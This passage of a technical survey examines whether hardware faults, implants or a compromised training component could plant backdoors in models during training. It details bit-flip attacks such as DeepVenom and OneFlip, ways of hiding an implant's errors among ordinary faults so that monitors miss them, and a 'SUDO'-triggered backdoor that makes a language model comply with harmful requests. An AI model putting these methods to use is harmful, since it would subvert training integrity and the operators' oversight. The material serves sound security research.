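| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the remedy, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The remedy eliminated this damage and slowed training by only about 1%. The test was favourable because the researchers switched the fault off during each recomputation. The method is also designed to ignore small disturbances, since recomputing after every one would waste time.

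The errors that cause the largest jumps in loss do not always have lasting effects. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted one component at a time in two models with roughly 130 million weights each. They measured the largest rise in loss during the run and the rise that remained at the end.

Their main finding concerns attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different words. For each word, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one word's query matches the other words' keys, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix the values. Errors in the values raised the loss sharply, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys had little visible effect at first but caused the largest lasting damage of any errors in the forward pass.

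These errors are hard to see because the scores are converted into shares. A share can't exceed 1, however absurd the score, so no oversized number is passed on to trigger an alarm. But the layer still mixes information from the wrong words, and the weight changes that follow build on that mistake. Errors in the values do produce oversized numbers, which later layers scale down and later training steps correct.

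In the backward pass, the harm from an error depended on the exponents of the gradients, and the error's location made little difference. Flipping the exponent bit that stands for 8 multiplies a number by 2⁸, or 256, if the bit is 0, and divides it by 256 if the bit is 1. An inflated gradient can dominate the weight update, while a shrunken one only drops out of it. Most gradients are tiny, and in tiny numbers more of the relevant exponent bits are 0, so random flips tend to inflate them. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same amount afterwards. The weight update stays the same, but flips in between are more likely to shrink a gradient than to inflate it.

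Along with this scaling, they computed every query and key twice and checked for oversized numbers elsewhere in the forward pass. In models with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion weights, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of a clean run, even under faults that ruined unprotected training. The protection slowed training by 1.65% in one model and 6.76% in the other. When only ten numbers were wrong, the check for oversized numbers caught 17 of 48 faults in the larger model and 7 of 48 in the smaller. The missed faults did little harm, so they hardly matter for reliability, but they matter more if someone has deliberately chosen the ten numbers.

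### How operators watch for faults

Computing everything twice would take too much compute, so operators look for signs of trouble that take little compute to check and repeat only the suspicious work. Google immediately repeats any step with unusual measurements and compares checksums, which are short summaries of each chip's intermediate results, to find the chip responsible. This takes a few minutes, while on earlier runs it could take engineers many hours.

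Lei and colleagues use two kinds of check. The first relies on recomputation, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them in the backward pass. The two versions should match to the last bit, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. The second check adds up the result of a multiplication in two ways. For example, multiplying the row (2, 3) by a table with rows (1, 4) and (5, 6) gives (17, 26), which adds up to 43. Adding up each of the table's rows first gives 5 and 11, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 11 is also 43. If a fault changes the 26 to 27, the totals no longer agree.

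Rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on healthy chips, so AEGIS has to tolerate small gaps. It repeats a multiplication only if the gap is unusually large, and it mostly does so when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It applies the second check to only a sample of multiplications to keep the slowdown to 0.86%. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, and they don't rule out others.

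Once something has visibly gone wrong, ByteDance uses another system, SDCHunter. It restarts from a checkpoint and gives two groups of machines identical data, so their results should match. The first pipeline stage where the results differ contains the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues report that training can resume within an hour of isolating that stage. Before SDCHunter, engineers usually suspected the software first and could spend weeks looking for a nonexistent bug.

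### Why the lack of accidental backdoors proves little

In these studies, faulty hardware produced models that were just as good but had different weights, models that were worse, and runs that crashed. None of the studies reports a natural fault that gave a model a coherent new behaviour, let alone one an attacker might have chosen. This is what we would expect from the direction argument when errors are untargeted.

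However, the researchers measured loss, accuracy and how often two models gave the same answers, rather than looking for hidden behaviours. A backdoor with a rare trigger would barely affect any of these measures. More importantly, we should expect random faults to produce no backdoors whether a well-aimed attack is easy or impossible, so the absence of such cases doesn't show which is true. It is good evidence about crude implants, such as a circuit that flips bits at random, but almost none about an implant that can work out which errors would steer training as the attacker wants.

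These experiments make even crude sabotage look less straightforward. Many of the faulty machines still trained good models. To do real damage, a saboteur would need either large or frequent errors, which monitoring catches best, or good timing. The results suggest that the best moments are the unstable early phase of a run and the last steps of fine-tuning, but an implant would have to detect them.

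Weight drift also makes subversion harder. After a single error, a run's weights gradually diverge from what they would otherwise have been. Even if an attacker had somehow predicted the clean run's weights and stored a matching direction in the implant, the implant's first errors would start to make that prediction obsolete.

### Ordinary faults as cover

The same tolerance could help an attacker hide. Corruption is routine in large clusters, and most incidents at ByteDance caused no visible failure. In one test, Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10%. The loss differed from an unaltered run's by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Corruption that began late wouldn't look strange either, since many real faults appear only after months of use.

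An attacker could try to hide an implant by keeping its errors within the range of ordinary faults. Suppose one copy of the model in a thousand has an implant that adds an error 5% as long as the correct gradient, about the worst that Ma and colleagues measured. Averaging across the copies reduces this to about 0.005%. Even if every error pointed in exactly the right direction, it would take 20,000 steps for them to add up to one ordinary step. Meta planned its largest Llama 3 run around a schedule of 1.2 million steps, so the attacker would get the equivalent of about sixty steps from the entire run. Adam's rescaling could increase that number, and forgetting could reduce it. Sixty well-aimed steps are not obviously too few to plant a narrow behaviour, so errors of this size may be enough for an attack, though the attacker would still have to find a way to aim them.

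A deliberate error would also differ from a natural one in ways that engineers might notice. Natural faults are intermittent, but this implant would have to push training in a consistent direction for most of the run. Lei and colleagues traced their incidents to computation and memory, and none to communication, probably because data in transit has several layers of error checking. A network card found altering gradients would therefore be unlike any incident that ByteDance's monitoring had recorded.

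If operators mistake an implant for an ordinary fault, this protects the attacker's identity more than the implant, because operators remove a GPU that returns wrong numbers whatever they think the cause is. If hundreds of machines had the same implant, incidents would also rise well above the usual rate. But removal isn't always permanent. The faulty machines that Ma and colleagues borrowed were due to be repaired and returned to service, and replacing the accelerator would not remove an implant in the network card or management controller.

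## Experiments that corrupt weights through hardware

Natural faults aren't targeted, so they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks. Since 2021, several teams have deliberately injected faults into neural networks during training and have repeatedly produced working backdoors. Their networks were image classifiers thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and most started from publicly available weights. How far the results apply to a frontier run depends on how much the attacks relied on those conditions.

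### Teaching a network to respond to a fault

*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea and tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. To be able to make the network answer "8" later, the attacker forces a group of neurons to output zero while the network trains on pictures of an 8. The correct answer is still "8", so the later layers learn to give that answer whenever the whole group outputs zero.

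After training, the attacker needs only a picture that makes every neuron in the same group output zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 1 when its inputs are 1 and 1. When its inputs are 1 and 3, the weighted sum is −1, and the neuron outputs zero because the sum is negative. Finding a picture that does this to the whole group took an ordinary laptop between five seconds and a minute.

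Breier and colleagues simulated the faults in software, applying them to half of the training images of the chosen digit. With as few as 25 neurons attacked, the network gave the attacker's desired answer for between 60% and 100% of the crafted images. Accuracy on normal digits stayed between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for an untampered network. The attacker had to see the training images to know when to inject faults, and later had to recover the weights of the attacked neurons.

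These networks started from random weights, as a frontier model does, and the attacker didn't have to know any weights in advance. The faults only marked certain examples, and ordinary training determined the weight changes. An implant that altered training data would have the same advantage, but it would also have difficulty recognising the right examples.

*On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) applied a similar idea to the memory that holds a network's intermediate values. The researchers took five image models pretrained on a large public collection of photographs and simulated faults on one image in every batch of 64. The models then gave the attacker's answer for nearly 100% of images containing the trigger, and their accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points. One model still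 learned the backdoor when only a tenth of the batches contained a fault, or about one image in 640.

In this design, the attacker finds the trigger after training rather than choosing it. Cai and colleagues did this by querying the model and keeping the pixels that raised its confidence in the target answer. The same kind of search on an untampered model produced patterns that worked less than a quarter of the time, so the faults made a real difference.

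*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended FooBaR's method to much larger image networks. The experiments started from public weights and continued training on the same photographs, with simulated faults on 90% of the images in one of a thousand classes. In one network, VGG-19, faults in a late layer gave a success rate of 98.3% after a single pass through the data, compared with 46% for a middle layer and 7% for an early layer. Another network, DenseNet-121, reached 89% only after ten passes, and even then it never gave the attacker's answer with more than 10% confidence.

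DeepBaR's backdoor is less impressive because the attacker needs the finished weights to craft the malicious images. Image classifiers are easy to fool even without tampering. In Martínez-Mejía and colleagues' comparison, an attack that changes only the input succeeds about 99% of the time. With the backdoor, the altered images look more natural and take fewer queries to produce.

### DeepVenom

The attacks above change the weights indirectly, by disturbing the calculations that training uses to update them. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated an attack on real machines that changes the stored weights directly.

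They used Rowhammer, a weakness of common memory chips. These chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in long rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. A program can therefore change data on the same machine that it has no permission to modify.

The victim in this scenario downloads a public image model, replaces its last layer with a new one for their task, and fine-tunes the whole model on clean data using a CPU. The attacker rents space on the same machine but has no control over the training.

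The attacker can't read the victim's weights, which change at every step. But fine-tuning changes them very little, so Cai and colleagues rehearsed the attack on five copies of the public model, each with its own random last layer, and looked for bits that had the same value in all five. Many of these bits were in the exponent. Flipping a low exponent bit multiplies or divides a weight by 2, 4 or 16. Flipping the highest one can multiply it by 2¹²⁸, which ruins the model, so they used only low ones. Almost every flip they planned in rehearsal also worked on the victim's model.

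The attacker also doesn't know the victim's new last layer, so Cai and colleagues targeted the layer before it. They identified neurons that are especially active for the target class, such as a particular road sign, and chose a trigger and a set of flips that together activate those neurons. Whatever last layer the victim trains will have learned to associate that activity with the target class.

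The remaining obstacle was that the model forgot the backdoor. The attacker used the rehearsal to find when the backdoor began to fade and scheduled more flips for those moments. The first round used the most flips, up to 20, while later rounds often needed only one or two. The backdoor also faded more slowly in later rounds.

The researchers ran the attack ten times on each of five combinations of model and task. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the victim's finished model assigned to the attacker's class.

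| Model and task | Weights | Bits flipped | Success with trigger alone | Success with trigger and flips | Accuracy, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, road signs | 138 million | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| ResNet18, everyday objects | 11 million | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3%, 80.2% |
| ResNet18, house numbers | 11 million | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 23 million | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4%, 98.3% |
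| Vision transformer, 100 kinds of object | 86 million | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8%, 85.5% |

On average, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time and reduced accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. In three of the five cases, the trigger alone fooled the untampered models roughly half the time, so the bit flips account for only part of the attack's success. The vision transformer is the most convincing case because the trigger had almost no effect without the flips. It is also the closest of these models to a language model in design, though it only classifies images.

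DeepBaR claims a higher success rate than DeepVenom, but its comparison appears to use the wrong numbers. It lists DeepVenom's rates as 97.4% on a VGG network and 97.0% on ResNet50, which are the rates for the rehearsal models. On the victims' models, DeepVenom reached 98.8% and 99.8%, higher than DeepBaR's 98.3% and 97.9%.

These results support the theoretical point that a well-aimed change can be tiny. A list of 49 bit positions in a model with 23 million weights would fit into fewer than 200 bytes, so an implant could easily store it, but identifying the right positions is hard.

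DeepVenom tolerated some wrong assumptions about the victim's settings. With the same optimizer but a step size two and a half times the default, average success fell to 85.5%. In the worst case, with a different optimizer, it fell to 58%. The attack could begin at almost any point in the fine-tuning with little loss, although success fell on some models when it began at the very end and missed rounds. The backdoor also lasted when Cai and colleagues trained two of the finished models further on clean data, one for ten more passes. Success declined by at most 1.3%.

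The attack was much more sensitive to a shortage of data. By default the attacker had 5% of the victim's training images. With 3%, success rates were still about 96% in the two models tested. With 1%, they fell to between 40% and 48%, because the attacker could no longer reliably tell which neurons to target.

When the victim's software forced every weight back into the range its layer had before fine-tuning, the attack's average success rate on two models fell to 39.7%. An attacker who knew about this limit and included it in the rehearsal got the rate back above 91%, but needed about three times as many flips.

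### A backdoor without knowledge of the task

A later attack by some of the same researchers doesn't need the victim's data. *WBP* (weight bit poisoning), by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the attacker has the public starting model and 256 images of the kind it was originally trained on, but doesn't know the victim's task or training settings.

Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's task, there is no target class for triggered images to imitate. WBP therefore selects bit flips that move the model's internal representation of a triggered image as far as possible from its representations of normal images. The model should then misclassify triggered images, whatever task the victim trains it on.

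For each model, one set of bit flips worked on every task tested. Across six models and 24 combinations of model and task, an average of about 26 flips succeeded 99.3% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned four of the models for ten times as long, the backdoors still worked 97.5% of the time. An older method that targets one fixed internal pattern succeeded only 23.4% of the time, even with 500 flips.

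However, WBP uses a weaker definition of success than DeepVenom. WBP counts any wrong answer, while DeepVenom counts only the answer that the attacker chose. WBP's attacker needs less knowledge, but in exchange can control only when the model fails, not how. That might be enough to get a weapon past an image scanner, but it couldn't make a coding model write one particular security flaw.

WBP also depends on a small number of influential weights. When Cai and colleagues assumed the victim could lock the thousand most critical weights against tampering, the attack's success rate fell below 4% on two models but dropped by only about 30% on two others.

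### From fine-tuning to pretraining

DeepVenom and WBP both require a known starting model, but pretraining, the long main run that produces a frontier model, starts from random weights. If the attacker rehearsed from different random weights, the planned bit flips would target unrelated weights in the real model. An attacker who learned exactly how the developer would generate the starting weights could reproduce them, but that alone would be of little use. The planned flips transferred to the victim's model because fine-tuning leaves most exponent bits unchanged, whereas pretraining changes practically all the weights by large amounts.

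DeepVenom rehearsed its attack by fine-tuning five copies of a small model, which takes little compute. The equivalent for pretraining would be five frontier runs, completed before the victim's run had finished. A smaller practice model can't replace them, because the flips target individual weights, most of which have no counterpart in a smaller model. Even a full-sized rehearsal would be subject to the weight drift seen on faulty machines.

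Access to data is a less serious obstacle. Much pretraining text is public, so an attacker could collect similar data, although the exact mixture is usually secret. WBP shows that an attacker needs none of the victim's data if the goal is only to make the model malfunction, without controlling how.

Surprisingly, the repeated flips are the condition that best suits an implant. DeepVenom's attacker follows a timetable from the rehearsal and never looks at the victim's results. An implant behind an air gap could also follow a timetable, if it were stored in the implant beforehand, and would need only a rough estimate of how far training had progressed. But the timetable works only while the victim's model forgets at about the same speed as the practice models, and nobody has tested that over a run as long as pretraining.

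To change a weight lastingly in a large cluster, an implant would have to be in a machine that holds the master copy of that weight, a complication that doesn't arise on a single CPU. DeepVenom found that training software keeps some copies of the weights in temporary memory and resets them at every step, so bit flips had to hit the permanent copy to have a lasting effect. Large runs commonly keep a high-precision master copy of each weight and make lower-precision working copies from it. An error in a working copy can influence one step's gradient, but it disappears when the software makes the next copy.

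The conditions are much easier to meet when training starts from existing weights. A company that fine-tunes a public model is in almost the same position as DeepVenom's victim, though it probably uses GPUs. Frontier developers also train their models further after pretraining, but the weights at that point are secret, so an attacker would have to steal them, rehearse the next stage and update the implant before that stage ended.

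None of these teams tried their attack on a model that generates text. A backdoor in an image classifier only has to raise one score above the others, but a language model backdoored to insert a subtle flaw into a program has to produce a long, coherent output.

### Whether Rowhammer reaches data-centre memory

DeepVenom's complete attack worked on the main memory of ordinary computers. The researchers tested two models on a GPU as well, but emulated the bit flips in software. Success stayed within 1.4% of the CPU results. The method of choosing flips therefore works on GPUs, but this test couldn't show whether Rowhammer does.

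In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) attacked an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory, and caused eight bit flips across the four sections of memory they tested. They caused none on an RTX 3080 laptop card or an A100. The A100 is a data-centre chip that uses HBM2e, a version of the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) generally used in chips for frontier training.

Lin and colleagues don't conclude that the A100 is safe. Its memory might need faster hammering, or it might have defences that stop the access patterns they tried but not others. Its built-in error correction could also have repaired flips before anyone saw them. HBM is not immune in principle, because other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips with special test equipment. That took around 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with a minimum of about 12,300 on the A6000.

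The few flips on the A6000 were enough to sabotage a model. Lin and colleagues moved a trained image classifier around in memory until a flip hit the highest exponent bit of one of its weights. Across five classifiers, this cut average accuracy from 71% to 0.08%. Flips in a weight's mantissa had almost no effect. A single untargeted flip therefore either wrecked the model or barely changed it, and neither result is close to instilling a behaviour the attacker chose.

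These tests ran with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits beside the data to repair a single flipped bit in a block or detect two. Three flips in a block can escape detection. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the defence against GPUHammer, and it would have repaired all eight flips.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte on GDDR6 cards, where GPUHammer had produced 16. It did this by accessing the target rows more intensively than the decoy rows that divert the memory's defences. Tests on four models of card with ECC off found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within blocks of the size that ECC protects. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

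They then switched ECC on, which they could do only on an A6000. The campaign produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one silent error, in which ECC processed three flipped bits as a single flip and changed a fourth bit that had been correct. Detected errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each made the card unusable until a reset.

An attack on a training run that caused 94 crashes for every silent error would be hard to hide, because a crash would send the run back to a checkpoint and alert the operators. The method is far better suited to interrupting a run than to subverting it. With about four days of preparation, however, the attackers could find useful combinations of flips without triggering the detected errors that cause crashes. They used these flips to take control of the computer that hosts the card. Someone with that much control could change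 weights through software and would no longer need Rowhammer.

Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on other cards, including an A30 with HBM2 and several newer models with graphics memory, and saw no bit flips. So neither team has flipped a bit in HBM, the type of memory that frontier training mostly uses. A Rowhammer attacker must also run a program on the same card as the victim, and a developer with its own cluster doesn't rent it to outside users.

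An implant could change weights without Rowhammer. Rowhammer is difficult in large part because the attacker lacks access to the hardware and so has to find weak memory cells, get the right weights into them and evade the memory's defences. A malicious circuit in the accelerator or its memory controller could write a different number directly. If it did so before the controller computed the ECC bits, those bits would match the wrong number and ECC would report no error.

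The absence of flips in HBM is therefore reassuring about remote attackers but hardly about implants. DeepVenom's emulated GPU test is a better model of an implant because it could change any bit. The attack still needed the public starting model, the data and the rehearsal to determine which bits to change. An implant makes flipping bits easy but doesn't help the attacker choose them.

### Attacks on finished models

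Hardware attacks have gone further against models that have finished training. In 2025, Li, Meng and colleagues showed with OneFlip that flipping a single bit can plant a backdoor in an image classifier. The flip increases one last-layer weight connecting a neuron to the target class, and the attacker adds a trigger to images that strongly activates that neuron. If the flip doubles the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger drives the neuron to 10, the neuron adds 15 to the target's score instead of 7.5. Normal images activate the neuron much less, so the classifier's answers for them rarely change.

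Warnecke and colleagues built a malicious circuit into the design of a commercial accelerator. The circuit stays dormant until the accelerator runs a specific traffic-sign recognition model, then replaces 30 of the model's parameters to insert a backdoor. The stored model remains clean, so inspecting the file will reveal nothing wrong.

Other designs, such as *HAMLOCK* and the 2026 co-attack on language models, split the backdoor between a finished model and the chip that runs it. An October 2026 demonstration involving Eclypsium and NVIDIA also used a finished model. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

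All of these attacks benefit from fixed weights. An attacker who has a copy of the finished model can compute the best change, test it, measure its side effects and try again if it fails, while the target weight keeps the same location and value. None of this holds during pretraining. OneFlip's single bit flip is powerful because of what the rest of the network has already learned, and early in a run the network hasn't learned it yet. Later, the useful bit exists, but the attacker doesn't know where it is, and the next thousand steps may change what it does.

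Warnecke's circuit has two further advantages over an implant in a training cluster. Its designers can leave space for the 30 replacement parameters and fill them in once the target model exists. The circuit also applies the same replacement every time the model runs, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive later training.

An attacker with access to the supply chain might therefore prefer to target the machines that run finished models rather than the machines that train them. But the backdoor then exists only where the malicious hardware is. A Rowhammer flip disappears when the operator reloads the weights from disk, and a model moved to clean accelerators behaves normally. A backdoor inserted during training is saved in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, regardless of the hardware.

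## Experiments in which the attacker controls part of the training computation

Rowhammer lets an attacker change a few bits. A capable implant might do more, such as controlling a whole accelerator, swapping training examples or rewriting gradients before the optimizer uses them. Several teams have given an attacker this kind of control and measured what the attacker could do with it. They all used software or a whole malicious machine rather than a hardware implant, and assumed that the attacker already had control.

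### One stage of a language model

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an implant in a frontier cluster. The paper considers projects in which strangers pool their computers and each runs one stage of a pipeline. The researchers split the layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, into four equal stages, which together fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and, because it was a middle stage, never saw a prompt or an answer.

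The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for help making malware, whenever the prompt ended with "SUDO", and to respond safely otherwise. The attacker did nearly all the work beforehand, starting from the same public model. The attacker froze the other three stages and trained only the second until the model behaved as planned, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get the change in each of that stage's weights. During the real run, the attacker added these changes to the stage's weights in ten equal parts, spread over the first third of the run.

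Another model judged whether replies to harmful prompts were safe. The trigger raised the share of unsafe replies from 20% to 94%. Fine-tuning without any attack also left about 20% of replies unsafe, so the backdoor accounts for the increase. The error on held-out finance conversations was almost the same as in a clean run.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the prompts. When they instead added the whole list at the start of the run, the same safety training erased the backdoor. DeepVenom's repeated bit flips also outlasted a single early change. However, the gradual version in Ersoy and colleagues' comparison also benefited from later injection, since its last instalment had to survive about 500 steps of fine-tuning, while the single injection had to survive all 750. Their safety training was also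 mild, with 500 steps at a tenth of the fine-tuning step size.

Ersoy and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model from the middle of a pipeline. Earlier attacks on pipeline stages only degraded the model, and those in *SENTINEL* (2026) are also meant to interrupt training. But Ersoy and colleagues report results for only one model and one fine-tuning dataset, and their attacker knew two important things in advance.

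The attacker knew which layers the stage would contain, but an attacker without this information could prepare a separate list for each plausible stage. The attacker also knew the exact starting weights, which would be much harder to do without. Like DeepVenom's rehearsed bit flips, the list worked because fine-tuning barely changes the weights. Ersoy and colleagues argue that a decentralised project has to use a public model, since participants would otherwise see proprietary weights. A frontier developer with its own cluster can keep its starting weights secret.

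### A component inside and a partner outside

An attacker can avoid needing to know the model's weights by splitting the work between a component inside the cluster and a partner outside it. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) hid a malicious component in the runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on the available chips. The outside partner contributed a single poisoned image to the training data. The image contained a visual trigger for the model to learn and a faint noise pattern that only the component could recognise.

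The component compared every incoming image with the secret pattern. When it found a match, it removed the noise, so that the model would not learn the wrong trigger, and saved the image. It then inserted the image into 200 later batches and multiplied its gradient by five, so that one image counted as much as a thousand. That is 2% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, although Rahaman and colleagues put the effective share at 20%.

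The experiments used two kinds of trigger. Without the component, attacks using a single poisoned image had success rates between 0.1% and 3.2%. Adding the component raised the rates to more than 97% on CIFAR-10, about 95% to 96% on CIFAR-100, and 92% to 93% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 97% for all three, but its detailed results support this only for CIFAR-10.) The models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on normal images. Two filters that look for suspicious training images missed the single poisoned image every time, although they caught most of the poisoned images when these made up 2.5% of the data.

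This division of labour greatly reduces the information the attacker needs inside the cluster. The component needs the secret pattern, but it doesn't need the weights, the architecture or the trigger in advance. The partner chooses the trigger and the desired answer, and ordinary training determines how the weights change.

This is especially relevant to an implant because its designers finish their work before the model exists. They could build it to recognise a secret mark and leave the choice of behaviour until years later. The air gap would not necessarily stop the partner from communicating that choice, because the developer has to carry training data across it, and a marked example in that data could carry the message to the implant.

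The attack still requires a lot of access, because the component has to read the training examples and their labels, and change gradients after the backward pass but before the optimizer uses them. ONNX Runtime, the software that Rahaman and colleagues attacked, gives extensions this access. PyTorch, another common framework, exposes less to them. The partner also has to get the marked example into the training data and past the developer's filters. The mark also suits images better than text. A faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels survives cropping and changes of colour, but a slight change to a word produces a different word or a misspelling. Rahaman and colleagues didn't test this two-part backdoor on a language model.

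They did use the component to plant something simpler in language models with up to 7 billion weights. Near the end of fine-tuning, it added questions about an imaginary notebook entry, with one-word answers. Each answer encoded one of the developer's secret training settings, such as the step size, so an accomplice could learn them all by asking the released model nine ordinary-looking questions. The planted answers survived five passes of further clean training and began to fade at ten. This attack steals information rather than making the model act for the attacker, but it shows that a component inside the training software can give a language model a triggered response using only a few dozen stored sentences. However, those sentences had to make up 5% to 15% of the training text, which would be very conspicuous in a frontier run.

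### Earlier attacks on code, data order and timing

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an earlier attack in which the attacker never sees the training run and alters only the code that computes the model's error. The attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures, but not the actual data, the training settings or the finished model. During training, the malicious code copies incoming examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's chosen answer. It then combines the error on these copies with the ordinary error. Because the attacker can't know in advance how to balance the two, the code uses the gradients to set the balance as training goes on.

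One test used an image classifier trained on ImageNet from random weights. The attack code stayed inactive until the error fell below a set level, which happened in roughly the last third of training. The finished model was 65.3% accurate with or without the attack, but the attacked model labelled 99% of images containing the trigger as "hen". Another test used a language model with 82 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. When reviews mentioned the director Ed Wood, the backdoored model rated 98% of them positive, compared with 53% for a clean model. Anyone who wrote his name in a review would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

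The ImageNet result is important because the attacker had no starting model to practise on, whereas most of the other experiments started from trained weights. The backdoor still worked because the code used the model being trained to compute the necessary gradient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also partly solved the timing problem. One version of their code measured how fast the error was falling and activated when it levelled off, so the attacker didn't have to predict the training schedule.

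In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who could choose which genuine training examples the model saw and in what order, but could not alter them. They list the disk and the storage manager among the places where such an attacker could operate, and an implant could plausibly reach both.

An attacker who controlled the order of the training data could easily sabotage training. Sorting the examples by difficulty reduced the accuracy of classifiers of small photographs to close to that of random guessing. Even one pass through the data in a malicious order left a classifier about three percentage points less accurate 90 passes later.

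To plant a backdoor, Shumailov and colleagues looked for ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images containing the trigger. When the attacker could see the model, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the chosen answer for 91% of triggered images on average, though this varied by 13 points between target classes. Without access to the model, the best average was 68%, and it varied by 19 points. A second trigger reached at most 34% with access and 18% without, compared with about 10% by chance.

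The attacker without access to the real model had to train a second, smaller model alongside it and use that to estimate the gradients. This is practical for a classifier of tiny photographs, but a disk's controller could hardly train a useful stand-in for a frontier model. The attacker would also have to search for suitable examples before each malicious batch.

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber et al., 2020) tested an attack in which the attacker controlled only timing. The attack targeted asynchronous training, in which several workers update one shared model without waiting for each other. The attacker paused a worker early in training, when the step size was large, and released it near the end, when the other workers were taking much smaller steps. The delayed update moved the model away from what it had learned. If the paused worker's batch happened to contain too many examples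 of one class, the update also pushed the model towards that class, which the model then chose for up to about 40% of images instead of the normal 10%.

The attack worked in principle even against protected processors that verify both the code and the data, because the operating system still controls when each worker runs. But the model recovered if honest training continued, so the attacker had to strike at the very end, and the attack produced a crude bias rather than a backdoor. The attack also depends on asynchronous training, because in synchronised training a delay slows the run but does not change the result.

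### A server that averages updates to larger models

The largest models in these backdoor experiments have 7 to 8 billion weights. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train copies of a model on their own private data and send the updated weights to a central server, which averages them. In the experiment, the server is malicious and tries to make the model insert advertisements into its answers, for example by recommending a particular clinic when someone asks for one.

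The server can't see the private data, but the updates reveal some of it. Zhu and colleagues used the updates to work out which words had probably appeared in the training examples. They then had another language model write plausible questions and answers around those words, added the advertisements to some of them, and fine-tuned the final averaged model on the mixture just before its release. In the reported tests on several language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the backdoor usually worked for 90% to 100% of triggered questions.

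A preliminary experiment showed why the server needed the updates. Zhu and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor with 200 examples from each of three sources. Another model rated answers to ordinary medical questions out of ten, and gave the clean model 7.69.

| Source of the attacker's examples | Backdoor success | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
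| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The organisations' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

Even an attacker who controls the whole model can ruin its quality or end up with a weak backdoor by using the wrong examples. The attack avoided most of this problem by reconstructing examples that were close to the private data.

A network card that adds up gradients in an all-reduce is in a position somewhat like the server's, but it could do much less. The server received a complete update from each participant, based on only about 20 examples at a time. A network card would see slices of gradients, and in a frontier run these average over millions of words, which makes it far harder to recover any particular example. The server also trained the whole model itself for the last step. Zhu and colleagues attacked the final model because they expected further honest training to weaken anything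 planted earlier, so their results don't show whether a backdoor planted from this position would last.

### What each position is worth

| Study | Attacker's position | What the attacker knew or could see | Model | Result | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | One of four pipeline stages | Starting weights and layers in the stage | Language model, 1 billion weights | 94% unsafe replies with trigger | Over 60% after safety training |
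| Rahaman and colleagues | Component in the training software, plus an outside partner | A secret mark; examples and gradients during the run | Image classifier, about 11 million weights | 92% to 98% from one marked image | About 98% for one trigger type after pruning and retraining |
| Zhu and colleagues | Server that averages updates | The subject area and all updates, but no private data | Language models, 7 to 8 billion weights | Mostly 90% to 100% | Not tested, since the attack comes last |
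| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Code that computes the error | Task, kind of data and likely architectures | Image classifier, about 11 million weights; language model, 82 million | 98% to 99% | Attack continues to the end of training |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Supply of training data | Data passing through, with or without access to the model | Small image classifier | Up to 91% with access, 68% without | Backdoor planted at the end |
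| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Timing of workers | Mix of classes in each batch | Image classifier, about 11 million weights | Chosen class up to 40% of the time | Fades if training continues |

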